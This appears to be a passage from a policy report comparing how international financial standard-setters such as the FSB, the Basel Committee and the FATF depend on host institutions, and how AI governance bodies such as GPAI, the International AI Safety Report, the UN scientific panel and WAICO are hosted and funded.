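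The FSB's membership differs from the BIS Board's more in types of institution than in countries. Finance ministries, the European Commission and regulators outside the central banks hold 33 of the FSB's 70 seats, but central bankers run the BIS Board. If the non-central-bank members wanted a larger programme on stock markets or investment funds, they would need the central bankers on the Board to agree to fund it, even if the plenary approved it.

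There is little evidence that this has narrowed the FSB's work. In the year to March 2026, its staff discussed crypto-assets, private credit, audit quality and non-bank lending with firms and other outside groups. Securities regulators have a strong interest in these subjects, but central banks worry about them too, so the list does not show what would happen if regulators and central banks wanted different things. A better test would be a project that the plenary approved but the BIS Board refused to fund, and no such case is publicly known.

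### Basel III and climate risk

Two recent items on the Basel Committee's agenda went to its oversight group for direction. One was some members' slow adoption of Basel III, the package of bank capital and liquidity rules that followed the global financial crisis of 2007–09. The other was the Committee's work on financial risks from climate change.

In February 2025 the oversight group endorsed a work programme for 2025–26 that covered Basel III, risks to banks, digital finance and liquidity. Climate risk was not one of the programme's main themes. The group did agree to take stock of the climate work later that year, according to Risk & Compliance's *Governors and Heads of Supervision endorse work programme of Basel Committee* (2025).

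The group discussed both items in May. A&O Shearman's *GHOS Meeting* (2025) reports that the members unanimously reaffirmed that they expected everyone to adopt Basel III in full and as soon as possible. About 70% of the 28 member jurisdictions had adopted the standards or would do so shortly, but roughly eight had not, despite having agreed to them.

The public record does not show what BIS managers advised on either subject. They may have influenced the papers that the governors read. But the host's influence is limited, because a standard takes effect only when national authorities act, and the BIS cannot make them do so. The unfinished adoption of Basel III shows this limit.

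### Host bias or member bias

A critic could argue that the Basel arrangement favours the outlook of central banks. Central banks and the European Central Bank, including its supervisory arm, hold 29 of the Basel Committee's 45 seats. The present Chair and all ten past chairs the Committee lists came from central banks, although heads of separate supervisory agencies are also eligible. The Committee meets in a building owned by central banks and relies on a secretariat that the BIS provides.

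Critics make a similar complaint about the FATF, that rich countries write rules for poorer ones. In June and October 2026, six countries left its grey list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring and two joined it. None of the eight has its own seat in the FATF. FATF members have also been on the grey list, though, including Türkiye and South Africa.

Most of this bias, if it is one, would remain if the host changed. Central banks would still hold most of the Basel Committee's seats if it left the BIS, and countries outside the FATF would still have no vote if its secretariat left the OECD. The FSB's charter gives member jurisdictions more seats if they have large economies and active financial markets. Members chose these arrangements and could change them without asking the host.

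Defenders of hosting can also argue that consensus protects members from the host as well as from one another. The blacklist dispute supports this argument, because a few determined governments were enough to stop a decision. But a veto is less useful against influence over the agenda, because members may never learn about an option that the secretariat left out of a paper.

The exclusion of Russia's central bank is the best evidence that the host can influence decisions, because the BIS's decision took effect without any announced decision by the Basel Committee. But the exclusion concerned access to meetings, and it does not show that the BIS has changed the content of a standard.

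To find out whether a host has influenced decisions, a researcher would need cases in which the host and most members wanted different things. Early drafts would help, especially if they identified who proposed each change. If the host's preferred wording regularly survived when members were divided or indifferent, that would be evidence of influence. If the drafts moved towards the positions of the large economies whatever the host had suggested, the members' own power would better explain the outcome.

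Another method would be to compare work by hosted and independent bodies on the same subject. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which sets standards for securities markets, has its own secretariat in Madrid. Differences between its proposals and the Basel Committee's might reveal the BIS's influence, although securities regulators and central banks would probably disagree anyway.

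The drafts would be more direct evidence, but outsiders seldom see them. The Basel Committee normally publishes the comments it receives in public consultations, but these come after members have agreed on a proposal. The earlier papers stay in the secretariat's files at the BIS, and Swiss courts cannot order the bank to release them.

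## Renewing, changing or leaving a host

The FSB's agreement with the BIS runs until January 2028 and renews unless either side gives notice by about the end of January 2027. The FATF's arrangement with the OECD has no published end date or notice period. Few hosted bodies leave, but the experience of those that have left, or that bargained hard before moving in, gives some idea of the costs.

### The FSB's agreement with the BIS

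The two organisations signed the agreement on 28 January 2013, the day the FSB became an association. According to the FSB's press release that day, *Meeting of the Financial Stability Board in Zürich on 28 January* (2013), the agreement formalised the supply of money and other resources to the secretariat. Neither side appears to have published the text, but the FSB's accounts set out the main terms.

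After the first five-year term, the agreement renews automatically for five years at a time unless either party gives at least one year's notice before the current term ends. The BIS Board has also approved each extension in advance, the first on 15 November 2016, according to FSB (2019), and the second on 16 September 2021, according to PwC. The deadlines below assume that each term runs from the anniversary of the signing.

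| Term | BIS Board's decision | Last day for notice | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to January 2023 | 15 November 2016 | About 28 January 2017 | About 10 weeks |
| January 2023 to January 2028 | 16 September 2021 | About 28 January 2022 | About 19 weeks |
| January 2028 to January 2033 | None public by early December 2026 | About 28 January 2027 | – |

The Board didn't have to decide anything, because the agreement would have renewed automatically. It probably made its decisions early so that it could settle the next five-year budget and remove any doubt before the deadline.

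The Board would have approved the next extension in September 2026 if it had kept to its 2021 timetable. The accounts that the FSB's plenary approved on 30 June mention no extension beyond January 2028. The plenary met in Basel in mid-November. Yicai's Chinese news report on the meeting, *财政部副部长廖岷出席金融稳定理事会全体会议* (2026), lists financial vulnerabilities, artificial intelligence and crisis response among the topics. None of the FSB press releases from 11 to 25 November has a title about the agreement.

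This silence probably means little, since the FSB reported both earlier extensions in its annual reports and accounts. A notice of termination would be harder to keep quiet, because the FSB's secretariat must assess each year whether the association can continue to operate. International accounting rules require that assessment to cover at least 12 months after the end of the financial year. For the accounts to March 2027, that period includes January 2028. If either side gave notice in time, the FSB would have to address the loss of its main funder in those accounts.

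### How much certainty the FSB has

Under the notice clause, the FSB can count on only one more year of support on the day before the deadline. If the deadline passes without notice, it can count on six years, made up of the last year of the current term and the five years of the next. The Board's early decision in 2021 similarly extended the FSB's certain funding from 16 months to more than six years.

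The least time the FSB could have to find a new host therefore depends on the notice period, not the length of the term. If the BIS gave notice at the last moment, the FSB would have one year under ten-year terms with one year's notice, but two years under five-year terms with two years' notice.

The clause applies equally to both parties, but the BIS would find it easier to use. The BIS Board could presumably decide to give notice by itself. The FSB would need its plenary's approval, and the BIS could use its seat there to block the FSB's departure. The FSB's Articles do not require the BIS to recuse itself from a decision about its own contract.

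Other members could get around such an objection only by drastic means, such as resigning together and founding a new association. They would then lack the name, the secretariat and probably the G20's endorsement until they had negotiated for all three. Automatic renewal and the consensus rule together make staying likely, even when many members have doubts.

The Articles also tie the FSB to the BIS. Article 7 of the 2013 text names the BIS as the funder, under a renewable agreement. It allows voluntary contributions from members but does not provide for a compulsory fee. Article 1 places the association in Basel. The plenary would therefore have to amend the Articles to introduce a fee or move to another city, again with no member objecting.

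In its 2012 plan, the FSB put off deciding on a membership fee until its service agreement with the BIS expired. The BIS has extended the agreement each time, so members have had no deadline forcing them to decide.

The BIS is unlikely to give notice, for the same reasons that its money is dependable. A tighter budget is a more realistic risk. BIS managers have been drawing up a strategy that runs to the bank's centenary in 2030 and emphasises consolidation and "careful stewardship of resources" after years of expansion. The FSB's next term would begin during that strategy and end after it.

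### The FATF's open-ended mandate

According to Oxford International Organizations, the FATF's first three mandates began in 1989, 1994 and 1999 and ran for about five years each. The next two began in 2004 and 2012 and ran for about eight years each. The last was due to end in 2020.

Ministers replaced the FATF's mandate with an open-ended one on 12 April 2019 in Washington. They made it open-ended because, as they wrote in the accompanying declaration, the FATF had developed from "a temporary forum to a sustained public and political commitment". They also doubled the President's term to two years. Ministers can still review the mandate when they meet, but only "as necessary".

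Under an open-ended mandate, the FATF continues unless its members agree to end it, so a disagreement leaves it in place. When its mandate had a fixed term, the FATF needed a new agreement to survive, and a government that wanted concessions could threaten to withhold its consent as the end date approached. Another eight-year mandate would have ended in 2028, and governments would have had to negotiate its renewal while divided over Russia.

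The disadvantage is that nobody has to ask regularly whether the FATF is still needed or whether its powers extend too far. Ministers can raise these questions when they meet every two years, but they can leave without deciding, so they are under less pressure than if the mandate had an expiry date.

The 2019 mandate does not give the FATF a permanent right to its offices. It is a decision of the FATF's ministers with no legal force, and the OECD is not a party to it.

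No published agreement appears to commit the OECD to hosting the FATF for a set term or to giving it a set period of notice. The two may have exchanged letters or signed an internal agreement, and OECD Council decisions on budgets and posts may give the FATF some protection. But an outsider can't tell how much time the FATF would have to move if the OECD asked it to leave.

The OECD has put its terms in writing for at least one other body, the International Forum on TOSSD. Their memorandum of understanding makes the secretariat's third year depend on funding. The forum's work plan called for its steering group to check in the second quarter of 2025 whether it had enough financial commitments to keep the secretariat running in 2026. A clause like this protects the host from paying staff after donors stop contributing. It also warns the hosted body that funding may run out, but makes it hard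 to offer anyone a long contract.

The FATF's better protection is political, because the OECD takes decisions by mutual agreement among its 38 members. If ending the arrangement required a decision by the OECD Council, any of the 27 member governments that also belong to the FATF could block it. But if the arrangement depends on the Council regularly approving a budget or staff posts, a single government could disrupt it by refusing. Which of these applies matters more than the word "open-ended" in the FATF's mandate.

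### Two departures from the World Health Organization

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays for health programmes in poorer countries, began work in 2002 as a Swiss foundation. Like the FSB today, it had its own legal personality but relied on another organisation, in its case the World Health Organization (WHO), to employ its staff. The WHO also ran the Fund's administration under a service agreement.

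The Fund's board chose the executive director and decided how to spend the money, but WHO's rules applied to recruitment, pay and purchasing. Those rules were slow for a new, fast-growing body. They also made it unclear who was in charge, because the people carrying out the board's decisions were employees of WHO's Director-General. The FATF divides authority in the same way, but this seems to cause less trouble there, perhaps because its secretariat is small and doesn't distribute billions of dollars.

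The Fund took over its own administration at the beginning of 2009. It had prepared by signing a headquarters agreement with Switzerland in 2004, so it already had immunity there when it left its host. It gained control of its pay and hiring, and its executive director now answered only to the board.

In return, the Fund had to set up its own personnel, payroll and computer systems, and its staff left the United Nations pension scheme. It also lost the protection abroad that came with WHO employment, and has had to ask each country that receives its grants to give it immunities, which many have been slow to do. The Fund still depended on the World Bank, which continued to hold donors' money as its trustee.

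The Stop TB Partnership, an alliance of governments, charities, companies and others working against tuberculosis, made a smaller change. In 2015 it moved its secretariat from WHO to the United Nations Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which sells administrative services to other organisations. WHO had hosted the partnership while having its own tuberculosis programme and views on the subject, whereas UNOPS has no tuberculosis policy to defend. UNOPS also had experience managing grants and large purchases, which the partnership needed because it supplies medicines to many countries.

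The partnership had to move its contracts, grants and accounts to a new administrator and pay that administrator's fees. But its staff stayed in the UN system and kept UN immunities, so it didn't have to seek new legal protection as the Global Fund did. It became more independent of WHO but still relied about as much on a few large donors.

Changing hosts also exposed the partnership to the new host's problems. In 2022 the head of UNOPS resigned after an investment programme put about $60 million into companies connected to one family. The partnership had no part in this, but it relied on UNOPS to sign its contracts and handle its money.

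The total burden of either move is hard to establish, because much of it was staff time and delayed work. The two cases suggest that legal protection is the hardest thing to replace, because only governments can grant immunity, while many suppliers sell payroll services.

### The securities regulators' move to Madrid

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which never had a host like the BIS, moved its secretariat from Montreal to Madrid around 2000. Quebec's legislature had incorporated IOSCO by a private act in 1987. Before the move, in December 1999, Spain passed a law that recognised IOSCO and gave it tax privileges.

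IOSCO's reasons for leaving Montreal are poorly documented, and the Spanish offer may have mattered more than any quarrel in Canada. The obvious difficulties were practical, such as moving or replacing staff and finding an office. IOSCO did not also have to find a new funder, because its members paid fees.

IOSCO shows that a standard-setter can operate without an older international organisation to host it. It still needs a government willing to give it legal status, and a later parliament can change a status granted by ordinary law. A headquarters agreement like the BIS's, with its two years' notice, is harder for one side to alter. An organisation that relies on a national law might therefore ask for a separate promise of notice.

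### Bargaining before moving in

Countries negotiated over who would host the loss-and-damage fund, which helps developing countries cope with harm from climate change, before the fund had a secretariat. Many developing countries wanted a separate institution because they worried about the World Bank's charges, its habit of lending and the influence of the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, which has traditionally chosen its president. The United States and other rich countries favoured the Bank, partly because it could start sooner.

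The compromise, which governments adopted at the COP28 climate conference in Dubai in November 2023, invited the Bank to host the fund for an interim period of four years, subject to conditions. The fund's board would select its own executive director and set its own rules on who could receive money. The fund's founding rules would override the Bank's policies where the two differed. Developing countries that did not belong to the Bank would also have access to the fund, and the Bank's executive directors would not need to approve their requests. The Bank's charges had to be reasonable.

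The governments gave the Bank six months to confirm that it could accept these terms. If it refused or could not meet them, the fund's board would begin looking for a country to host an independent institution. The Bank agreed in 2024. At the end of the interim period, the board will use an independent evaluation of the Bank's performance as host to help decide whether to stay with the Bank.

On paper, these terms give the fund more protection than the published terms give the FSB or the FATF. Bargaining power explains much of the difference. The developing countries could reject the whole arrangement, and the Bank was not yet providing a service that the fund depended on. Once a secretariat has staff, files and a bank account with its host, its threat to leave is less believable.

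The conditions still have to work in practice. Secretariat staff on Bank contracts may follow the Bank's practices even where its policies don't apply. Four years is also a short time to recruit people, pay out money and prepare for a possible move, and the evaluation may come after leaving has become expensive.

### When the host itself weakens

A host can keep its promises and still lose the means to provide good services. The OECD is more exposed to this risk than the BIS because governments fund it. The United States pays the largest share of the OECD's core budget, a little under a fifth.

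In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of US membership in all international organisations, and in January 2026 he announced that the country would leave 66 of them, but not the OECD. He had, however, declared on his first day in office that the tax agreement brokered by the OECD had no force in the United States. A dispute like that has nothing to do with money laundering, but it could affect the FATF if it led to cuts to the OECD, which runs the FATF's offices.

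The direct effect on the FATF's bill would be modest. If the OECD lost a fifth of its income and recovered the money by raising all its charges by a quarter, the FATF's reported overhead charge of €956,000 for fiscal 2025 would rise by €239,000, or about 1.5% of the FATF's budget. An OECD hiring freeze would probably hurt the FATF more if it covered posts that FATF members pay for. The FATF would also suffer more if a large member stopped contributing to it, which is a separate decision from leaving the OECD.

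The BIS does not depend on annual payments from any government. Even if its net profit fell by 90%, the remainder would be more than seven times what it spends on the FSB. But it needs central banks to keep their reserves with it, so a loss of trust in the BIS would threaten both its deposits and the bodies it hosts. Its latest results show no sign of this, since its banking business set several records during the year.

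### Clauses that protect a hosted body

A long notice period is the most valuable protection, because it determines how much time the hosted body has in the worst case. One year would be tight for the FSB, which would have to replace its main funder, negotiate immunities with Switzerland or another country, and take over or replace nearly all its staff. The Global Fund had its Swiss headquarters agreement four years before it left WHO. It would be safer to require two or three years' notice from the host and less from the hosted body, so that the body doesn't trap itself. The agreement should also prevent the host from cutting the budget sharply during the notice period, since the host could otherwise give full notice and still force the body to leave early.

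The host should not be able to block the hosted body's decision to leave. For the FSB, it would be enough to require the BIS to abstain from plenary decisions about the hosting agreement. The other members would still need to agree among themselves, but the BIS would have no veto.

The body and its host should agree at the start on who owns the name and data, when neither side expects a quarrel. The FSB is an association with legal personality, so it can own its name and website address, though in 2013 its press releases still gave an email address at the BIS. The Basel Committee's website is part of the BIS's, so the committee would have more to separate if it left.

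If a secretariat moved its files from the BIS to an ordinary office in Basel, the files could lose their legal protection during the move. The agreement should require the host to hand over complete, usable copies and to keep the originals secure until the new premises have legal protection of their own. It should also specify who may read the old files afterwards, especially those with confidential information about banks or governments.

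Staff will be reluctant to follow a secretariat if they would lose their pension or their right to live in the country. A transfer clause could let them move to a new employer that recognises their length of service, while the old host remains responsible for the pensions they have already earned. Ending every expatriate contract at the same time would also bring forward the cost of moving staff home, so the parties should agree in advance who pays.

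A fallback host would step in if the main host suddenly could not do its job, for example because sanctions kept some members out of the building. A second organisation could agree to provide payroll, meeting rooms and secure storage for a limited period, at a price fixed in advance. It would need legal protection that can extend to the hosted body's staff and papers, and permission from its own host country if the law requires it. The loss-and-damage fund's governments instead agreed on a procedure for finding a new host, without naming one. That is cheaper, but it works only if the old host keeps the secretariat running while members search.

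## AI bodies that already rely on a host

At least four international bodies working on AI depend on a host. The OECD provides the secretariat of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), and the UN supports a scientific panel. A UK government institute supports both the International AI Safety Report and a network of national institutes that test AI models. China and 37 other countries are setting up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, which will be an organisation in its own right once its treaty takes effect.

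None of these bodies yet sets rules the way the Basel Committee does. The four hosted bodies mostly assess evidence, compare policies or work out how to test AI systems. They have less power than the financial standard-setters, so governments have had less reason to fight over who hosts them.

### GPAI before the merger

According to OECD (2024), France and Canada announced the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2019 to connect policymakers with AI researchers, and it began work in 2020 with a secretariat hosted at the OECD. Expert centres in Montreal and Paris, and later in Tokyo, did much of the research. The OECD hosted GPAI's meetings and papers, while the national institutions that ran these centres hosted its projects.

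In this period GPAI looked much like the FATF. It had no treaty, its secretariat was at the OECD, and several of its members were outside the OECD. It also made its own rules. For example, GPAI's revised *Terms of Reference* (2022) took effect after its Council approved them in Tokyo that November.

But GPAI's work overlapped with its host's more than the FATF's does. The OECD has no large programme on money laundering, whereas it had worked on AI policy since 2016 and adopted the first intergovernmental recommendation on AI in 2019, a year before GPAI started. Governments that belonged to both therefore supported two sets of meetings on similar questions in the same building.

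### The merger of 2024

At the members' request, GPAI's secretariat prepared the plan for a merger. According to GPAI (2024), the Executive Council discussed the plan on 7 March, 4 June and 26 June 2024. It approved the plan on 26 June and sent it to ministers, who were to decide in writing. The result was announced at a summit in New Delhi on 3–4 July, hosted by India, which chaired GPAI.

The plan created an "integrated partnership" that kept GPAI's name. OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024) lists lower costs and less duplication among its aims. All members of either body would take part as equals, and more countries could join by consensus.

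The partnership started with 44 countries, according to an OECD database, made up of the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Before the merger, GPAI had 28 member countries and the European Union, so 16 OECD countries that had never joined GPAI gained a place in the partnership and, presumably, a say over who could join next.

The merger therefore reduced the share of member countries outside the OECD from 21% (six of 28) to 14% (six of 44). Malta and Saudi Arabia, also outside the OECD, had joined by February 2026, according to GPAI (2026). If no other country joined or left, the share rose to 17% (eight of 46).

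Today GPAI has a Council, a Plenary and a Steering Group, and the OECD Secretariat supports them. The Council sets GPAI's general direction. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes it as a meeting of ministers and senior people from business, civil society and other groups. GPAI admits new members by consensus, which implies that each government can block an applicant, but it is unclear whether the business and civil society representatives have any formal part in decisions.

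### Whether the OECD absorbed GPAI

The OECD has absorbed much of GPAI as an organisation, as the European Union's position shows most clearly. The EU was a GPAI member before the merger. According to the OECD, it now takes part in GPAI under the same protocol to the OECD's founding convention that lets it join in the OECD's other work. In the FATF, by contrast, the European Commission is a member in its own right.

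The merger also makes it harder for GPAI to leave the OECD. If it had stayed separate, GPAI could have moved to another city with its members' consent and a few new staff. Now it would have to build a new secretariat, separate its projects from the OECD's AI programme, and decide whether the 16 countries that joined through the OECD were still members. Those countries have little reason to agree to a move, since they can already work on AI at the OECD.

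Defenders of the merger can point out that GPAI's members asked for it and approved it. Members from outside the OECD also gained the ability to discuss AI on equal terms with OECD countries, which they cannot do in most other OECD work. According to the co-chairs' statement from the February 2026 Council meeting, ministers praised the "integrated partnership" and noted countries' growing interest in joining. A statement from the partnership's own leadership is weak evidence of success, but two countries did join.

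Hosting probably made the merger more likely. The secretariat that wrote the plan already worked at the OECD, and its staff would not have to move or change employer. They had no obvious reason to favour a plan that would take GPAI elsewhere, though there is no evidence that they steered the members. A government that wanted to keep GPAI separate would have had to argue for paying twice for similar work.

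The OECD's usual mix of assessed and voluntary contributions probably now covers the cost. It is unclear how much GPAI's members outside the OECD pay. They may take part at little cost, but they have no vote in the OECD Council, which controls the organisation's budget and staff rules.

The expert centres were outside the OECD, so the merger did not absorb them in the same way. In its 2024 announcement, the OECD promised that all three would "continue to take an active role" in the partnership's work. It also planned to combine GPAI's experts and the OECD's own networks into one community. This left the centres with a less distinct role, and they still depended on their home countries for support. It is unclear how much of GPAI's research they do now.

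### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. The UK commissioned it after hosting the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the secretariat was at the UK AI Safety Institute. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

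The International AI Safety Report does not appear to have legal personality, and the UK government does much of a publisher's work for it. An update in November 2025 (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025) appeared in a UK government department's research series and listed an email address at that department for the secretariat.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists nine members of the secretariat at the British institute and others at Mila, a research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. The chair therefore has some staff who do not work for the British government. It is unclear who pays the Mila staff.

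A host like this has more at stake in the contents than the BIS or the OECD usually does. The UK has its own AI laws to consider and its own companies to promote. The AI Security Institute also tests models and publishes research, so a survey of the evidence may have to assess work by the same organisation that employs much of the survey's secretariat.

Several rules limit the UK's influence. The chair has final authority over a report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* also requires reports to stay neutral on policy, make no recommendations, rely on high-quality sources and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. These requirements stop the UK from using a report to endorse a British bill, for instance, but they are less effective against subtler choices, such as how much space each risk gets.

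An advisory panel provides a further check. Its members are nominated by the 30 countries invited to the Bletchley summit and by the UN, the OECD and the EU, according to the UK government's notice on the panel's membership for the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel can tell the chair that a draft is unbalanced, but its role is to advise. No government has to approve the text, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line.

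This arrangement protects the authors from governments that dislike a finding, but it also means governments have not committed to the findings. That is probably a good trade-off for a survey of research. It would not work for a standard-setter, whose members have to adopt the standards they agree on.

The British secretariat was meant to be temporary. The original procedures covered only two editions, both planned for 2024, and asked the secretariat to look at options for later years. When the second edition came out in January 2025, the UK promised to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". Talks in the UN, the network of AI institutes and other forums would inform the choice, according to a UK government press release.

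The 2026 edition still had its secretariat in London and Montreal. The UK's promise to host the secretariat has no deadline, which protects the report until governments find it a new home but doesn't force them to agree on one. The loss-and-damage fund's hosting arrangement got a four-year limit and an evaluation of the host, and either would have put more pressure on the countries behind the report to agree. The UK could presumably also withdraw, since its promise is political and doesn't appear to be backed by a treaty or contract.

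### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. In 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and said that the UK would be the Network Coordinator.

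The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026).

The network appears to have no legal personality, common budget or staff of its own. When it launched in San Francisco in November 2024, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but these were separate commitments, not a fund the network controlled. Each institute seems to pay for its own staff and travel.

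As coordinator, the UK planned to turn the members' discussions into more detailed guidance, according to the UK AI Security Institute. By 2026 the network had a document on best practice for evaluations. The coordinator therefore does work similar to that of a small secretariat, but its staff belong to one of the members. The BIS is also a member of the FSB, which it hosts, but unlike the UK it has no national AI industry to protect.

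The United States has a different kind of influence. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where members discussed how to run automated tests of AI models. NIST (2026) reports that the meeting's "preliminary consensus" reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guide to such tests. NIST also promised that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

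NIST has an interest in presenting the meeting as a success for CAISI, but its account fits the earlier example of the capital ratio, where the drafter gained from the others' flexibility. The institutes with the most staff and the best access to AI companies will often have a draft ready. A neutral secretariat could help smaller institutes by preparing papers that start from several members' methods.

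The network has little formal structure, so an institute can leave by no longer attending, and the members can choose another coordinator. But the network's continuity depends on each government's interest in the subject. The UK's AI Security Institute currently coordinates the network and supplies part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, so a cut to its budget could disrupt both.

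### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel was established "within the United Nations". Because it is part of the UN, it is not a separate legal person. Resolution 79/325 sets out the panel's terms of reference and creates the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where the panel's reports are discussed.

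Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and without pay, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reports that more than 2,600 people applied, so about one in 65 got a place. Secretary-General António Guterres drew up the list, and the General Assembly appointed the members.

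Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. He has therefore led both of the main international reviews of AI research. The membership listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members* includes people from universities, companies, civil society and governments, and covers all five of the UN's regions.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) supports the panel. According to ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, it also advises UN leaders on AI and promotes international cooperation on it. ODET therefore has its own views on the subject, as WHO had on tuberculosis while it hosted the Stop TB Partnership, and it might prefer a report that makes cooperation look urgent.

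The resolution gave the panel very little financial security. Paragraph 10 asks the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources and mandates", using capabilities across the UN system. The journalist Sherwin Bryce-Pease read this paragraph to Guterres at a press conference and pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July. Guterres answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according to a UN transcript.

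In practice this means the UN has to do less of its other work, or somebody has to make a voluntary contribution. A panel that is supposed to assess AI impartially could then depend heavily on a large donor. Unpaid members also need an employer who will let them spend time on the panel, which a university or a company can often do more easily than a small charity or a research institute in a poor country.

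Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticises the panel for failing to show that it is independent of either industry or states. The Secretary-General shortlisted the panel's members, and governments had to appoint them. Its reports have to be ready for the Global Dialogue, whose calendar the panel does not control. In a fast-moving field, the experts may therefore have to publish before an important question is settled.

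The appointment process is a fair concern, but members have some protection because they serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. A government that dislikes a finding cannot order them to change it. The three-year term also limits what a government can do to a member before the next selection in 2029. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so that selection will take place under a different Secretary-General.

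The panel has better legal protection than most hosted bodies. Under UN treaties, experts who carry out missions for the UN have immunity for their official acts, and the panel's members probably qualify. A company would therefore have trouble suing them over a description of its AI model.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement defines WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

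Eight more countries joined WAICO soon afterwards, bringing the total to 37, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Of the 37, 16 were in Asia (where SESEC counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the OECD, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI. These three are half of the six non-OECD countries that entered the merged GPAI in 2024. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of AI institutes.

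WAICO may not yet exist in law. Its agreement takes effect after three ratifications, according to an analysis by a professor of international law (Magliveras, 2026). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Russia's government accepted it on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. It is unclear whether a third country has ratified or accepted it.

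Chinese officials call all 38 countries "founding members" of WAICO, but under the agreement a signature alone does not make the organisation operational. Three days after China ratified the agreement, a foreign ministry spokesperson said WAICO was still in preparation, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report.

WAICO's Council, made up of all members, will make decisions, and its Secretariat will carry them out. Under the agreement, the Council should seek consensus. If every effort to reach it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision, as long as at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision at a meeting of that size. Fewer than half of the members could therefore commit the organisation, which is impossible in the FSB or the FATF.

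Because the threshold for starting is low, a few early members could set the rules. If the first three members were China, Russia and one other country, two of them would make a quorum, and China and Russia could outvote the third even if it attended. They could adopt rules of procedure, financial regulations and a scale of contributions before most other founders had ratified. Those founders could change the rules later, but only by consensus or a two-thirds vote.

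Members will pay annual contributions. The scale will draw on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and may take account of a country's development and ability to pay. The UPU assigns a number of units to each class, and a country's bill depends on its share of all the units:

contribution = budget × country's units / total units

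Suppose WAICO had a budget of $10 million and 38 members: one with 50 units, seven with 10 each and 30 with one each. Each of the 150 units would come to about $66,700, so the smallest members would each pay that amount and the largest would pay $3.3 million, a third of the budget. These numbers are invented, but such a scale could leave a body of 38 countries dependent on one of them.

The agreement also allows WAICO to receive money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and income from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they must not distort WAICO's purposes. This rule is sensible, but the Council may find it hard to refuse a generous offer. For example, an AI company could gain goodwill by paying for training in countries where it hopes to sell.

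WAICO does not appear to have a public budget. Researchers at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies noted that little was known about its funding or how it would work. China will probably pay most of the early costs, since it proposed the organisation, provides its seat and has promised AI training for developing countries. A member can leave with at least a year's notice, but still owes what it had already agreed to pay.

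China is WAICO's host state, as Switzerland is for the BIS, and WAICO has no host institution. Its secretariat should be able to employ its own staff and sign its own contracts. But one government could have a good deal of influence if it provided the building, most of the money and many of the first employees. The terms of a headquarters agreement with China will show how well WAICO can protect its files and staff from the Chinese authorities.

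### How the AI bodies compare with the financial ones

| | GPAI | International AI Safety Report | Network of AI institutes | UN panel | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Partnership within the OECD's work | No apparent legal personality | No apparent legal form | Part of the UN | Treaty organisation; may not be in force yet |
| Payer | Probably OECD and voluntary contributions | UK government; payer for Mila staff unclear | Each member, apparently | Existing UN resources; possibly donors | Members, plus approved outside money |
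| Employer of staff | OECD | UK government and Mila | National institutes | UN | Its own secretariat, once it has one |
| Who decides | Member governments | Chair | Members | Panel on its findings; General Assembly on its mandate | Council, by consensus or two-thirds vote |
| How it could leave | Members would have to separate it from the OECD | Governments would have to agree on a new home | Members could choose another coordinator | General Assembly would have to change its status | No host institution to leave |
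| Closest financial body | FATF, until 2024 | None | Basel Committee, but without a host | None | None; more like the OECD itself |

Until the merger, GPAI resembled the FATF in having its own ministers. But GPAI duplicated an existing OECD programme, while the OECD mostly leaves money laundering to the FATF, which remains a separate body. A hosted body is probably at greater risk of a merger if its work overlaps with its host's than if it only shares the host's offices.

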